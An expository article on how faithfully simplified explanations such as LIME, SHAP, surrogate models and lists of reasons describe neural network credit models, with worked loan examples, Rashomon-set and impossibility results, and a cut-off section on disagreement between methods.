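# How faithful are simplified explanations of neural network models in finance?

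## What is an explanation of a financial model, and what would make it faithful?

Banks, insurers and trading firms use models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as the chance that a borrower will stop repaying. Traditional credit scores use a few inputs and a formula that an analyst can read. Many firms now also use neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of simple calculations whose numerical weights a computer has adjusted to fit past data. A network can capture patterns that a short formula misses, but it can contain thousands of weights, and an analyst cannot learn why a particular customer was rated high risk by reading them.

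Firms therefore explain the network with a simpler description, such as a ranking of inputs or a short list of reasons. This explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what the model does. However, the same explanation can fit models that behave differently, and there can be several explanations for a single decision.

### From a loan application to a refusal

Suppose a bank trains a network on past loans. The network's input is an application, written as a list of numbers $x$, such as income, debt payments as a share of income, and late payments in the past two years. Its output $f(x)$ is a probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay. People at the bank then choose a threshold, say 10%, and the bank refuses anyone above it. An applicant who spends 45% of income on debt payments and has paid late twice might receive a default probability of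 18%, so the bank would refuse the loan.

Financial firms use AI for more than credit. Fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%) are the most common risk and compliance uses of AI in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). UK firms still make limited use of AI that trades on its own, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026).

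*Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) distinguishes two uses of neural networks in option pricing. A network can approximate an existing pricing formula to speed up the calculation, and its results can still be checked against that formula. It can also replace the formula with relationships fitted to market data, but then it is hard to tell what is driving a price, which is the same problem as with the loan model.

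People want explanations for different reasons. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes developers looking for faults, banks that must justify a score, and applicants who want to contest a decision or improve their chances. Validators inside the bank check the model independently of the team that built it, and supervisors check the bank. In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and links it to accountability and consumer trust.

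Jung and Bracke, of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, examined these demands using a model of mortgage default fitted to data on 6 million UK mortgages. A customer wants to know what drove a particular decision, which calls for a local explanation. A manager wants to know what drives the model's outputs in general, which calls for a global explanation, and may also want to know how the new model differs from the old one. A regulator may want to know how the model works, including how it would behave in conditions not covered by its data. Jung and Bracke found this last request the hardest to satisfy, because a flexible model doesn't follow a simple line that can be extended beyond the data.

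### Kinds of explanation

Five kinds of explanation recur in credit. The table applies each to the refused applicant.

| Kind | What it consists of | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | A simple model fitted to the network's outputs and read in its place | Refuse when debt payments exceed 40% of income |
| Feature attribution | A number for each input's share in one output | Debt payments added 7.5 percentage points to the default probability, late payments 6.5 |
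| List of reasons | The inputs that counted most against the applicant, usually in order | Debt payments too high for income; recent late payments |
| Counterfactual | A changed application that would have had a different outcome | With debt payments at 20% of income, the bank would have approved the loan |
| Written narrative | Connected prose, from a person or a language model | Existing commitments leave little room for a new loan, and recent late payments add to the concern |

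All five are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after the bank has built the model. An interpretable model, such as a scorecard with a few coefficients, is simple enough to understand without a post-hoc explanation.

One kind of explanation is often made from another. A lender may compute attributions, keep the largest few as its list of reasons, and turn the list into prose. US law requires a list of principal reasons when a creditor refuses credit, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that developers have proposed algorithmic explanation methods to produce it. Each step loses information. The list above no longer shows that the two inputs counted almost equally, and the narrative makes late payments seem minor.

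Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information by definition. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which model and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

### How the main methods work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a small surrogate around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its result as

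$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the application, $f$ is the network, and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, such as weighted sums of a few inputs. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, for instance the number of inputs that $g$ uses. The instruction $\arg\min$ picks the $g$ with the lowest total, and $\xi(x)$ is that winning model. For weighted sums, the mismatch is

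$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of the application, and $z'$ is the same copy in simplified form, for example with a yes-or-no entry for "debt payments above 40%". $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as that distance grows.

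The software generates many altered applications, runs each through the network, and fits $g$ to the network's outputs, giving more weight to applications close to the original. The fit doesn't use data on whether borrowers repaid. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where the network's output is highly nonlinear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring the remaining mismatch and showing it to the user.

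Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, they divide the gap between the applicant's output and that of a reference profile, the comparison applicant against which the software computes the attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with a single reference profile Baseline Shapley. With the reference profile written as $r$, the share of input $i$ is

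$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\Big[f\big(x_{S\cup\{i\}};\,r_{N\setminus (S\cup\{i\})}\big)-f\big(x_S;\,r_{N\setminus S}\big)\Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, $|N|$ is their number, and $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$. $f(x_S;\,r_{N\setminus S})$ is the network's output for an application that combines the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$ with the reference values for all the others. The square bracket is the change in output when input $i$ switches from the reference value to the applicant's. An exclamation mark denotes a factorial ($3!=3\times2\times1$). If the inputs are switched one at a time, the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

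In an example with two inputs, the reference applicant has debt payments at 20% of income, no late payments and a default probability of 4%. Switching only the debt figure to the refused applicant's 45% raises the probability to 8%. Switching only the late payments raises it to 7%, and switching both raises it to the refused applicant's 18%. Debt therefore adds 4 percentage points when switched first (from 4% to 8%) and 11 when switched second (from 7% to 18%), an average of 7.5. Late payments add 3 points when switched first and 10 when switched second, an average of 6.5. The two averages sum to 14 points, the gap between 4% and 18%.

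SHAP, the common software form, usually compares an applicant with a set of reference applicants. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) showed that several of these methods amount to averaging the attributions from single reference applicants, so the result is always a comparison with whoever is in the set.

Fidelity measures how often a surrogate matches the model it stands for. For decisions it is

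$$\mathrm{Fid}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[d_g(x^{(j)})=d_f(x^{(j)})\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of test applications, $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$th of them, and $d_f$ and $d_g$ are the decisions that follow from the network and from the surrogate. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ. For probabilities, an average gap between the two outputs does the same work.

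A surrogate can have high fidelity overall and still be wrong about every applicant in a particular group. Suppose the surrogate is the rule that refuses anyone with debt payments above 40% of income, and that 40 of 1,000 test applicants exceed that limit but have no late payments. The network's estimate for those 40 is 8%, and the bank accepts them, but the rule would refuse them. If the rule agrees with the network on everyone else, its fidelity is still 96%.

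### Prediction, faithfulness and the world

A bank can ask whether its model predicts well, whether an explanation matches the model, and whether either describes how borrowers behave. People often assume that a yes to one question means a yes to another.

The most familiar way to evaluate a network is to test its predictions. The bank keeps some past loans out of training and compares the network's probabilities with what the borrowers did. But the bank cannot learn from a good result why the network works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into two topics, Christianity and atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

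Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. It does not depend on whether the borrower repays, so even a mistaken prediction can have a perfectly faithful explanation, and a developer needs one to find the mistake. Measuring faithfulness requires further choices, and the resulting measures can disagree.

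A loan officer also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether its reasons are sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg call that quality plausibility, and argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation used by someone who relies on it for a decision with legal consequences.

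Fidelity is evidence of faithfulness but does not guarantee it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that treating matching outputs as proof of a matching process assumes that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful in lending. If heavy debts and high card balances nearly always occur together, a surrogate that uses card balances can reproduce the decisions of a network that uses debts, and its readers will get the wrong reason for those decisions.

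An explanation's link to the world is even looser than its link to the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of computing Shapley values. The interventional version replaces input values without regard to correlations between inputs, and gives no credit to an input the model ignores. The observational version accounts for those correlations, so it can give credit to an ignored input that is correlated with one the model uses.

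To compare the interventional and observational versions, they trained a simple model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each version, then reset up to ten inputs to the average, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. In a second test, on gene data, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational version identified more of those 40.

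Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the purpose, and that a refused applicant needs the one that is true to the bank's model. The argument for this is stronger than the evidence from the loan experiment. In a linear model, the formula for an input's interventional value gives the change in the prediction when that input is reset to its average, so the experiment was almost bound to favor that version. The experiment also measured only the model's predictions, so it gives no reason to think that an applicant who made those changes would become more likely to repay.

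### Many models, many explanations

A little notation shows where the looseness comes from. Write an explanation as

$$E=A(f,x,s)$$

where $A$ is the explanation procedure, $f$ the model, $x$ the application and $s$ the settings of the procedure: the reference profile, the width $\sigma$, the number of altered copies, the length of the list of reasons. The applicant sees $E$ and usually none of the rest. In the next table, network A is the model used so far. Networks B and C are alternatives the bank might have trained instead, and all three give the refused applicant the same 18%.

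| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments 20% of income, no late payments (reference) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Debt payments 45%, no late payments | 8% | 11.5% | 5% |
| Debt payments 20%, two late payments | 7% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Debt payments 45%, two late payments (applicant) | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Points due to debt payments | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Points due to late payments | 6.5 | 6.5 | 12 |

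In the first case, two different models receive the same explanation, so $A(f_1,x,s)=A(f_2,x,s)$ although $f_1\neq f_2$. Networks A and B give the applicant identical attributions. But if the applicant reduces debt payments to 20% of income, network A's figure drops to 7% and the bank approves the loan, while network B's drops to 10.5% and the bank refuses again. The attribution is computed correctly for both networks, but the applicant cannot tell from it which one the bank is using.

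In the second case the model stays fixed while the procedure varies, so $A(f,x,s_1)\neq A(f,x,s_2)$. If we keep network A but compare the applicant with someone who has the same debts and has always paid on time, the starting point becomes 8%, late payments account for all 10 points of the gap, and debt accounts for none. Both attributions are correct, each for its own comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference point for such comparisons, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally.

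Counterfactuals vary in the same way. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, an applicant with a credit score of 640 could pass 700 by either raising income from 40,000 to 60,000 or cutting card use from 85% to 30% of the limit. They warn that a bank could pick whichever explanation suits it, for instance by choosing reference data that make a sensitive input look unimportant.

In the third case, the model and the explanation both vary while accuracy stays the same. Suppose networks A and C predict past repayments equally well. This is quite possible if heavy debts and late payments usually occur together. The bank's records then contain few borrowers with only one of these problems, and only those borrowers' records could distinguish the networks. The applicant's main reason for refusal is debt under network A but late payments, by a wide margin, under network C. Such differences between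 the explanations of equally good models for the same case are called explanatory multiplicity.

An applicant could not tell the second case from the third, since both produce two conflicting lists of reasons for one refusal. But the difference matters to a validator because the remedies differ. If the procedure varies, the bank can hold its settings constant and justify them. If the model varies, each list may be entirely faithful to its own network, and improving the explanation method will not make the lists agree.

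The third case has a long history in statistics. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces the term "Rashomon effect" to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used it for the multitude of different equations that reach about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. The Rashomon set is

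$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z)\le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}},Z)+\epsilon\big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $Z$ is a randomly drawn loan with its inputs and outcome, and $L$ is the loss, a penalty for predicting that outcome badly. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. The benchmark $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ might be the model the bank uses today, and $\epsilon$ is the extra loss the bank will accept, so increasing it can only add models to the set.

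*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and proposes a definition that isn't limited to loss: two models belong to the same set if they come within an agreed margin of each other on every performance measure that matters to the developer. A lender could add stability over time or equal error rates across groups to these measures, which would shrink the set. The paper attributes the set's existence to information lost because data simplify the world and because a developer has only a finite sample of them. Better data reduce the information lost through sampling, but not through simplification.

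A bank cannot list every model in the Rashomon set for a large neural network, but it can train a number of networks and keep those that perform about as well as the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this smaller collection the empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only models that the chosen training procedures produced. Even if the reasons given for refusing an applicant are the same for ten of these networks, they could be different for another network that is just as accurate but was trained another way.

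## Why can one explanation fit several different models?

Every explanation leaves out part of the model it describes. If two models differ only in that part, they receive the same explanation, as networks A and B did.

### Three scoring models with one explanation

The loss is easier to trace in a smaller example. Suppose a lender checks each application for two warning flags. Flag $a$ equals 1 if the applicant has a short credit history, and flag $b$ equals 1 if the applicant uses most of the limit on their credit cards. Otherwise each flag equals 0. The lender turns the flags into a risk score and refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. The score could come from any of three models, all unrelated to the earlier networks. The applicant has both flags, and the reference profile has neither.

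| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | $2a+2b$ | $4ab$ | 4 if either flag is present |
| Neither flag (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short history only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| High card use only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Both flags (applicant) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Points a flag adds when switched on first | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Points a flag adds when switched on second | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley values of the two flags | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
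| Decision once one flag is gone | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

In model A, each flag adds two points, with or without the other. In model B, neither flag adds any points alone, but both together add four. In model C, either flag alone adds four points, and the second adds none. Each flag's contribution, averaged over the two orders in which the flags can be added, is two points in all three models.

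The applicant can't quickly lengthen their credit history, but they could pay down the cards. The score would then fall to 2 under model A and to 0 under model B, and the lender would approve the loan in either case. Under model C, the score would stay at 4, and the lender would refuse the loan again despite the repayment.

Many more models fit the same explanation. Write $t$ for the score of an applicant with exactly one flag, whichever flag it is. Then

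$$\phi_a=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(t-0)+(4-t)\big]=2$$

and the same holds for $b$. Since $t$ cancels, the attribution is (2, 2) for every value of $t$, whereas the decision after the applicant pays down the cards depends on nothing else.

Subtracting flag $b$'s Shapley value from flag $a$'s still gives the score with only flag $a$ minus the score with only flag $b$. If the two values are equal, the applicant can work out that removing either flag would lead to the same score, but not how much one flag alone changes the score.

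Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe the same gap in a credit refusal where income and loan amount have the largest weights. The applicant cannot tell from the weights whether changing one of these inputs would reverse the refusal, whether both would have to change, or whether changing both would still not be enough. They propose explaining a decision with a set of inputs that reverses it when all of them are changed, but not when only some are. Under models A and B, each flag alone is such a set. Under model C, only the two flags together are, so the applicant would know to remove both. Models A and B still share an explanation, and the difference between them would matter if the lender started refusing at 2 points instead of 3.

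### How much an attribution leaves out

There are $2^n$ ways to mix an applicant's values for $n$ inputs with those of a reference profile. Given the reference score, it takes $2^n-1$ numbers to describe how the model scores the other mixtures, but an attribution has only $n$ numbers.

Game theorists worked out the consequences long before anyone applied Shapley values to credit models. In their terms the inputs are players, and the score of a mixture is the value that a group of players creates together. Kleinberg and Weiss (1985), in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*, observed that two games have the same Shapley values exactly when the difference between them is a game in which every player's Shapley value is zero. Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018), in *Games with Identical Shapley Values*, survey the ways to construct such differences. Because the formula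 is linear and can produce any list of $n$ numbers, the differences have

$$2^n-1-n$$

independent directions. A developer could change the model's scores along any of them without altering a single attribution.

| Inputs | Numbers that describe the model's behaviour | Numbers in the attribution | Invisible directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,013 |
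| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1,048,555 |

One construction, easy to carry out by hand, takes any group of two or more inputs and adds a fixed amount to the score of every mixture in which exactly one member of the group has the applicant's value. This changes no Shapley value. Béal and colleagues call this the "dog eat dog" game, since a set of players creates value only when it contains exactly one of the rivals. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n-1-n$ such groups, one for each invisible direction. With two flags there is only one. Adding 2 points to the one-flag applications turns model B into model A, and adding 4 instead turns it into model C.

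The count of hidden directions assumes that the score of each mixture can vary freely, which the reader's knowledge of the model may rule out. For an additive model, in which each input contributes separately, ten numbers describe ten inputs completely. If inputs interact only in pairs, ten inputs need 55 numbers, so an explanation with ten numbers leaves 45 directions hidden. The count also doesn't measure how large the differences between models are. A real credit model might differ from an additive one in a thousand directions, but very little in each.

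Reporting attributions for groups of inputs as well as single inputs can tell these models apart. In the example, the score with both flags minus the two one-flag scores is 0 for model A, 4 for model B and −4 for model C. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that attributions to single inputs cannot represent some very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, while attributions to groups can. But a complete set of group terms for ten inputs adds 1,013 numbers to the original ten, which is too many for a simplified explanation.

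### Surrogates and notices

A bank can measure a surrogate's fidelity on only a limited number of cases. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow 1,048,576 different applications. If the bank tests 10,000 of them and the surrogate's decisions always match the network's, measured fidelity is 100%, but the network could still decide differently from the surrogate on any of the more than one million untested applications.

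The bank may never receive most of those applications. If it drew its 10,000 test cases at random from its usual applicants, it can be about 95% confident that the surrogate disagrees with the network on fewer than 3 in 10,000 such applicants. That confidence does not extend to a new group of customers, or to people who change their finances in an unusual way because of the explanation.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves that a surrogate simpler than the model it explains must differ from the model on at least one input. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its outputs. If a simpler surrogate matched the model on every input, it would give a program for those outputs that is shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

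Rao's argument also relies on the fact that at most $2^{k+1}-1$ functions have a program of $k$ bits or fewer. For example, five yes-or-no inputs allow 32 different applications, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for which ones to approve. Only 2,097,151 descriptions have 20 bits or fewer. If every rule had to have a description that short, each description would stand for about 2,000 rules on average.

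The theorem still leaves room for accurate surrogates. It concerns the complexity of the function a network computes, so a network with thousands of weights may compute something simple, and a short explanation could then be exact. The proof also does not show how often the surrogate and the model disagree, or whether this would affect any real applicant. Rao also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate within its region.

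A local explanation guarantees nothing about how a model behaves outside the region it covers. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) compares local linear explanations to the tangent to a curve, the straight line that touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there. Countless curves can share a tangent at one point but differ elsewhere. Similarly, two credit models can have the same local explanation for an applicant who uses 60% of their card limit but give quite different scores at 30%.

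Lists of reasons are shorter still. Suppose a lender must choose four reasons from a standard list of 20 and the order carries no meaning. There are then

$$\binom{20}{4}=4{,}845$$

possible notices. Among any 4,846 models that refuse the same applicant, at least two must produce the same notice, however different they are otherwise. In the two-flag example, a notice based on any of the three models would give a short credit history and high card use as the reasons. The applicant would lose even the numbers, quite apart from the problem of how to rank a reason that operates only in combination with another.

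### The impossibility theorems

So far the differences have concerned mixtures of an applicant and a reference profile. People also use attributions to predict the effect of a small change, such as lowering card use from 60% to 55% of the limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such predictions are justified.

The theorems apply to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the reference set. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the attribution its function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the reference profile to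 the applicant.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the input can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, with some reference applicants outside the neighbourhood in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the applicant with a function made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

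Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. The case of a single input shows how. Completeness then determines the attribution:

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

where $x$ is the applicant's value and the average runs over reference applicants $X$. Leave the curve near $x$ alone and bend it upwards or downwards further away. The average moves, so the attribution can take any value while the behaviour near the applicant stays the same. A default probability that rises with card use near the applicant can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls.

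They state the main result as a limit on testing. Imagine a user who looks at an attribution and decides between two hypotheses, such as "raising this input raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". Specificity is the chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when the second is true, in each case for the least favourable model in the class. For every possible way of reading the attribution,

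$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both and reaches the same limit. So no one can safely infer from a positive attribution that raising the input will raise the output, or from a zero attribution that the output does not respond to the input.

An explanation method that fails on the least favourable model may still work on the network a bank actually trains. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of very simple formulas with one input and one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and tested 20 cases per dataset. To find the right answers, they moved each input by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's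 output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular tasks and no better than guessing on others.

The experiments used small networks and public datasets, so they are only indirect evidence about a bank's own model. They also tested whether attributions predict the effect of a small change in an applicant's data, but the attribution methods compare the applicant with people whose data may be very different. An attribution can describe that comparison correctly and still be useless for predicting the effect of a small change. The results are best taken as a warning about how people read attributions, since they give no evidence that the software computes the wrong numbers.

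Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a broader conclusion that doesn't depend on a particular question. They start with all the models in a class that would give the applicant the observed output, then keep those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some samples of other applicants, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs than the original set could. Otherwise, the explanation adds nothing to what the reader knows about how the model treats other applicants.

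By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of other applicants in small regions, give each one any output, and leave the first applicant's attribution unchanged. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree has at most $K$ levels of questions. Such a tree has at most $2^K$ different outputs, so it cannot match every possible combination of outputs for a large enough set of other applicants.

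Günther and colleagues prove the negative result for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. A validator with 10,000 SHAP explanations is formally no better off than an applicant with one, unless the validator also knows a limit on the model's complexity. A validator can usually look up this limit in the model's settings, but an applicant cannot.

The standard is strict because it counts only models that the reader can rule out with certainty. A validator who has seen thousands of consistent explanations may reasonably consider some models unlikely, but Günther and colleagues leave such arguments to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where a misleading hint does little harm.

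Bilodeau and colleagues note that the usual methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model. They add that for a sufficiently small change to an applicant's values, the model's slope at those values is enough to tell whether the output responds. For larger changes, someone with access to the model can answer a narrow question by running the model on altered applications.

They calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose the question is whether the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when one input changes by up to $\delta$, and that the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of input. After $m$ runs at random points, specificity is 1 and

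$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^m$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. Allowing ten inputs to change together raises the number of runs to roughly 20,000, because that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A computer can still do this easily for ten inputs, but not for a hundred.

In the two-flag example, two runs of the model are enough, one without the first flag and one without the second. The lender can do them instantly, but the applicant normally has no access to the model and must rely on what the lender chooses to disclose.

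### Measuring what is missing

If an attribution has to leave something out, the software could report how much. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure this. An input's Shapley value is an average of the changes in score when that input switches to the applicant's value, taken over every combination of the other inputs. This average describes the input perfectly only if all the changes are equal, because it hides any differences between them.

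The formal definition is

$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i$$

The function $v$ gives each mixture's score minus the reference score. The list $\nabla_i v$ has one entry for each switch of a single input. That entry is the change in score if the switched input is $i$, and zero otherwise. The game $v_i$ assigns a value to each mixture so that its list of changes, $\nabla v_i$, is as close as possible to $\nabla_i v$ in squared distance. The value of $v_i$ for the full application is the Shapley value of input $i$. The residual $r_i$ is the difference $\nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$, which is zero exactly when the input adds the same amount in every combination.

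In the two-flag example, the changes for a flag are 2 and 2 under model A, 0 and 4 under model B, and 4 and 0 under model C. The residual has length 0 for model A and length 2 for models B and C. A validator who saw these lengths would know not to read the attribution for model B or C as the effect of removing a flag. The validator could not tell from the length alone which of those two models the lender was using, but could tell from the residual's entries, which have opposite signs in the two models.

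Kumar and colleagues give a similar pair of models with three inputs:

$$f_1=x_1+x_2+x_3,\qquad f_2=x_1+2x_2x_3$$

When all three inputs equal 1 and their averages in the reference data are zero, both models output 3 and every input has a Shapley value of 1. Raising $x_2$ to 2 increases the output of $f_1$ to 4 and that of $f_2$ to 5. The residuals are all zero for $f_1$. For $f_2$, they are nonzero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ but zero for $x_1$ and for the pair $x_2,x_3$ taken together, which shows that these two inputs interact only with each other.

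Such interactions also appeared in a model fitted to real data. A small decision tree predicted whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. In one case, knowing only the light level raised the expected probability of occupancy from 24% to 40%. When the hour was already known, adding the light level lowered the probability from 25% to 1%. The two effects nearly cancel, leaving light with a Shapley value of about −4 percentage points. The large residual is a warning not to conclude from this small value that light hardly mattered.

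The exact calculation has to cover every combination of inputs, which limits it to about 20 or 30 inputs, and many credit models have more. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions when they see residuals, and they caution that users may misunderstand residuals, as they do Shapley values.

### When the missing part matters

A defender of simplified explanations could reply that every useful summary loses information. Economists use average income, for example, even though it conceals how incomes vary. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic of a model, much as an average is a statistic of a dataset. They argue that a statistic is useful when people know which question it answers, and they use the p-value as a cautionary example. A p-value is the probability of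 data at least as extreme as those observed if a hypothesis is true. It has a valid use, but people often mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true.

A practical check is whether the user's question has the same answer for every model that shares the explanation. If it does, the information missing from the explanation is irrelevant to that user.

| Question about the two-flag applicant | Model A | Model B | Model C | Is the attribution (2, 2) enough? |
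|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far is the score above the reference score? | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points | Yes |
| Does one flag count more than the other? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Would the lender approve with one flag gone? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does each flag add the same amount regardless of the other? | Yes | No | No | No |

The information an explanation leaves out can matter little to a bank but decide the outcome for an applicant. Suppose the two flags nearly always occur together, so that only 1% of applicants have exactly one. Models A and C make the same decision for the other 99%, and a manager who wants a rough picture of the portfolio can ignore the difference. But an applicant who pays down the cards in response to the explanation joins the 1% for whom the models can disagree. People who act on an explanation tend to move into the combinations that the attribution averaged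 away.

A supervisor may have a different question again, and Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, show that a summary is more useful when it is designed around that question. They trained a complex credit-scoring model on data from more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 inputs for each. They then simulated a regulator who could see only a simple description of the model based on a few variables, and who could use that description to restrict the lender's choice of model.

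Left alone, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator used a short description based on the variables that best summarised the model's overall behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When the regulator instead chose variables closely related to differences between the groups, it fell to nearly zero. Both descriptions left out most of the model, but the second kept the part relevant to the regulator's concern. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

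The regulator in this simulation knew in advance what to look for. When Blattner and colleagues considered a regulator worried about defaults in a recession, the useful description used different variables, those that signal how repayment changes with the economy. A supervisor who receives only the description designed for group differences could therefore miss a model that underestimates losses in a downturn, just as a supervisor who receives a general summary can mistake an unfair model for a fair one.

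## Why can one model receive several explanations, and which of them is faithful?

A bank can explain the same refusal by the same network twice and get two different lists of reasons. The bank has to choose an explanation method and its settings, and each choice can change the reasons the applicant reads.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) collected the early evidence in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They were bothered when two explanations had different top inputs, a different order, or opposite signs for the same input, but not when only the numbers differed, because the methods use different units. One data scientist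 had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a,E_b,k)=\frac{|T_k(E_a)\cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

where $T_k(E)$ is the set of $k$ inputs with the largest attributions in explanation $E$, ignoring signs. Two lists of four reasons that share three have an agreement of 0.75. A stricter version counts a shared input only if it holds the same position in both lists.

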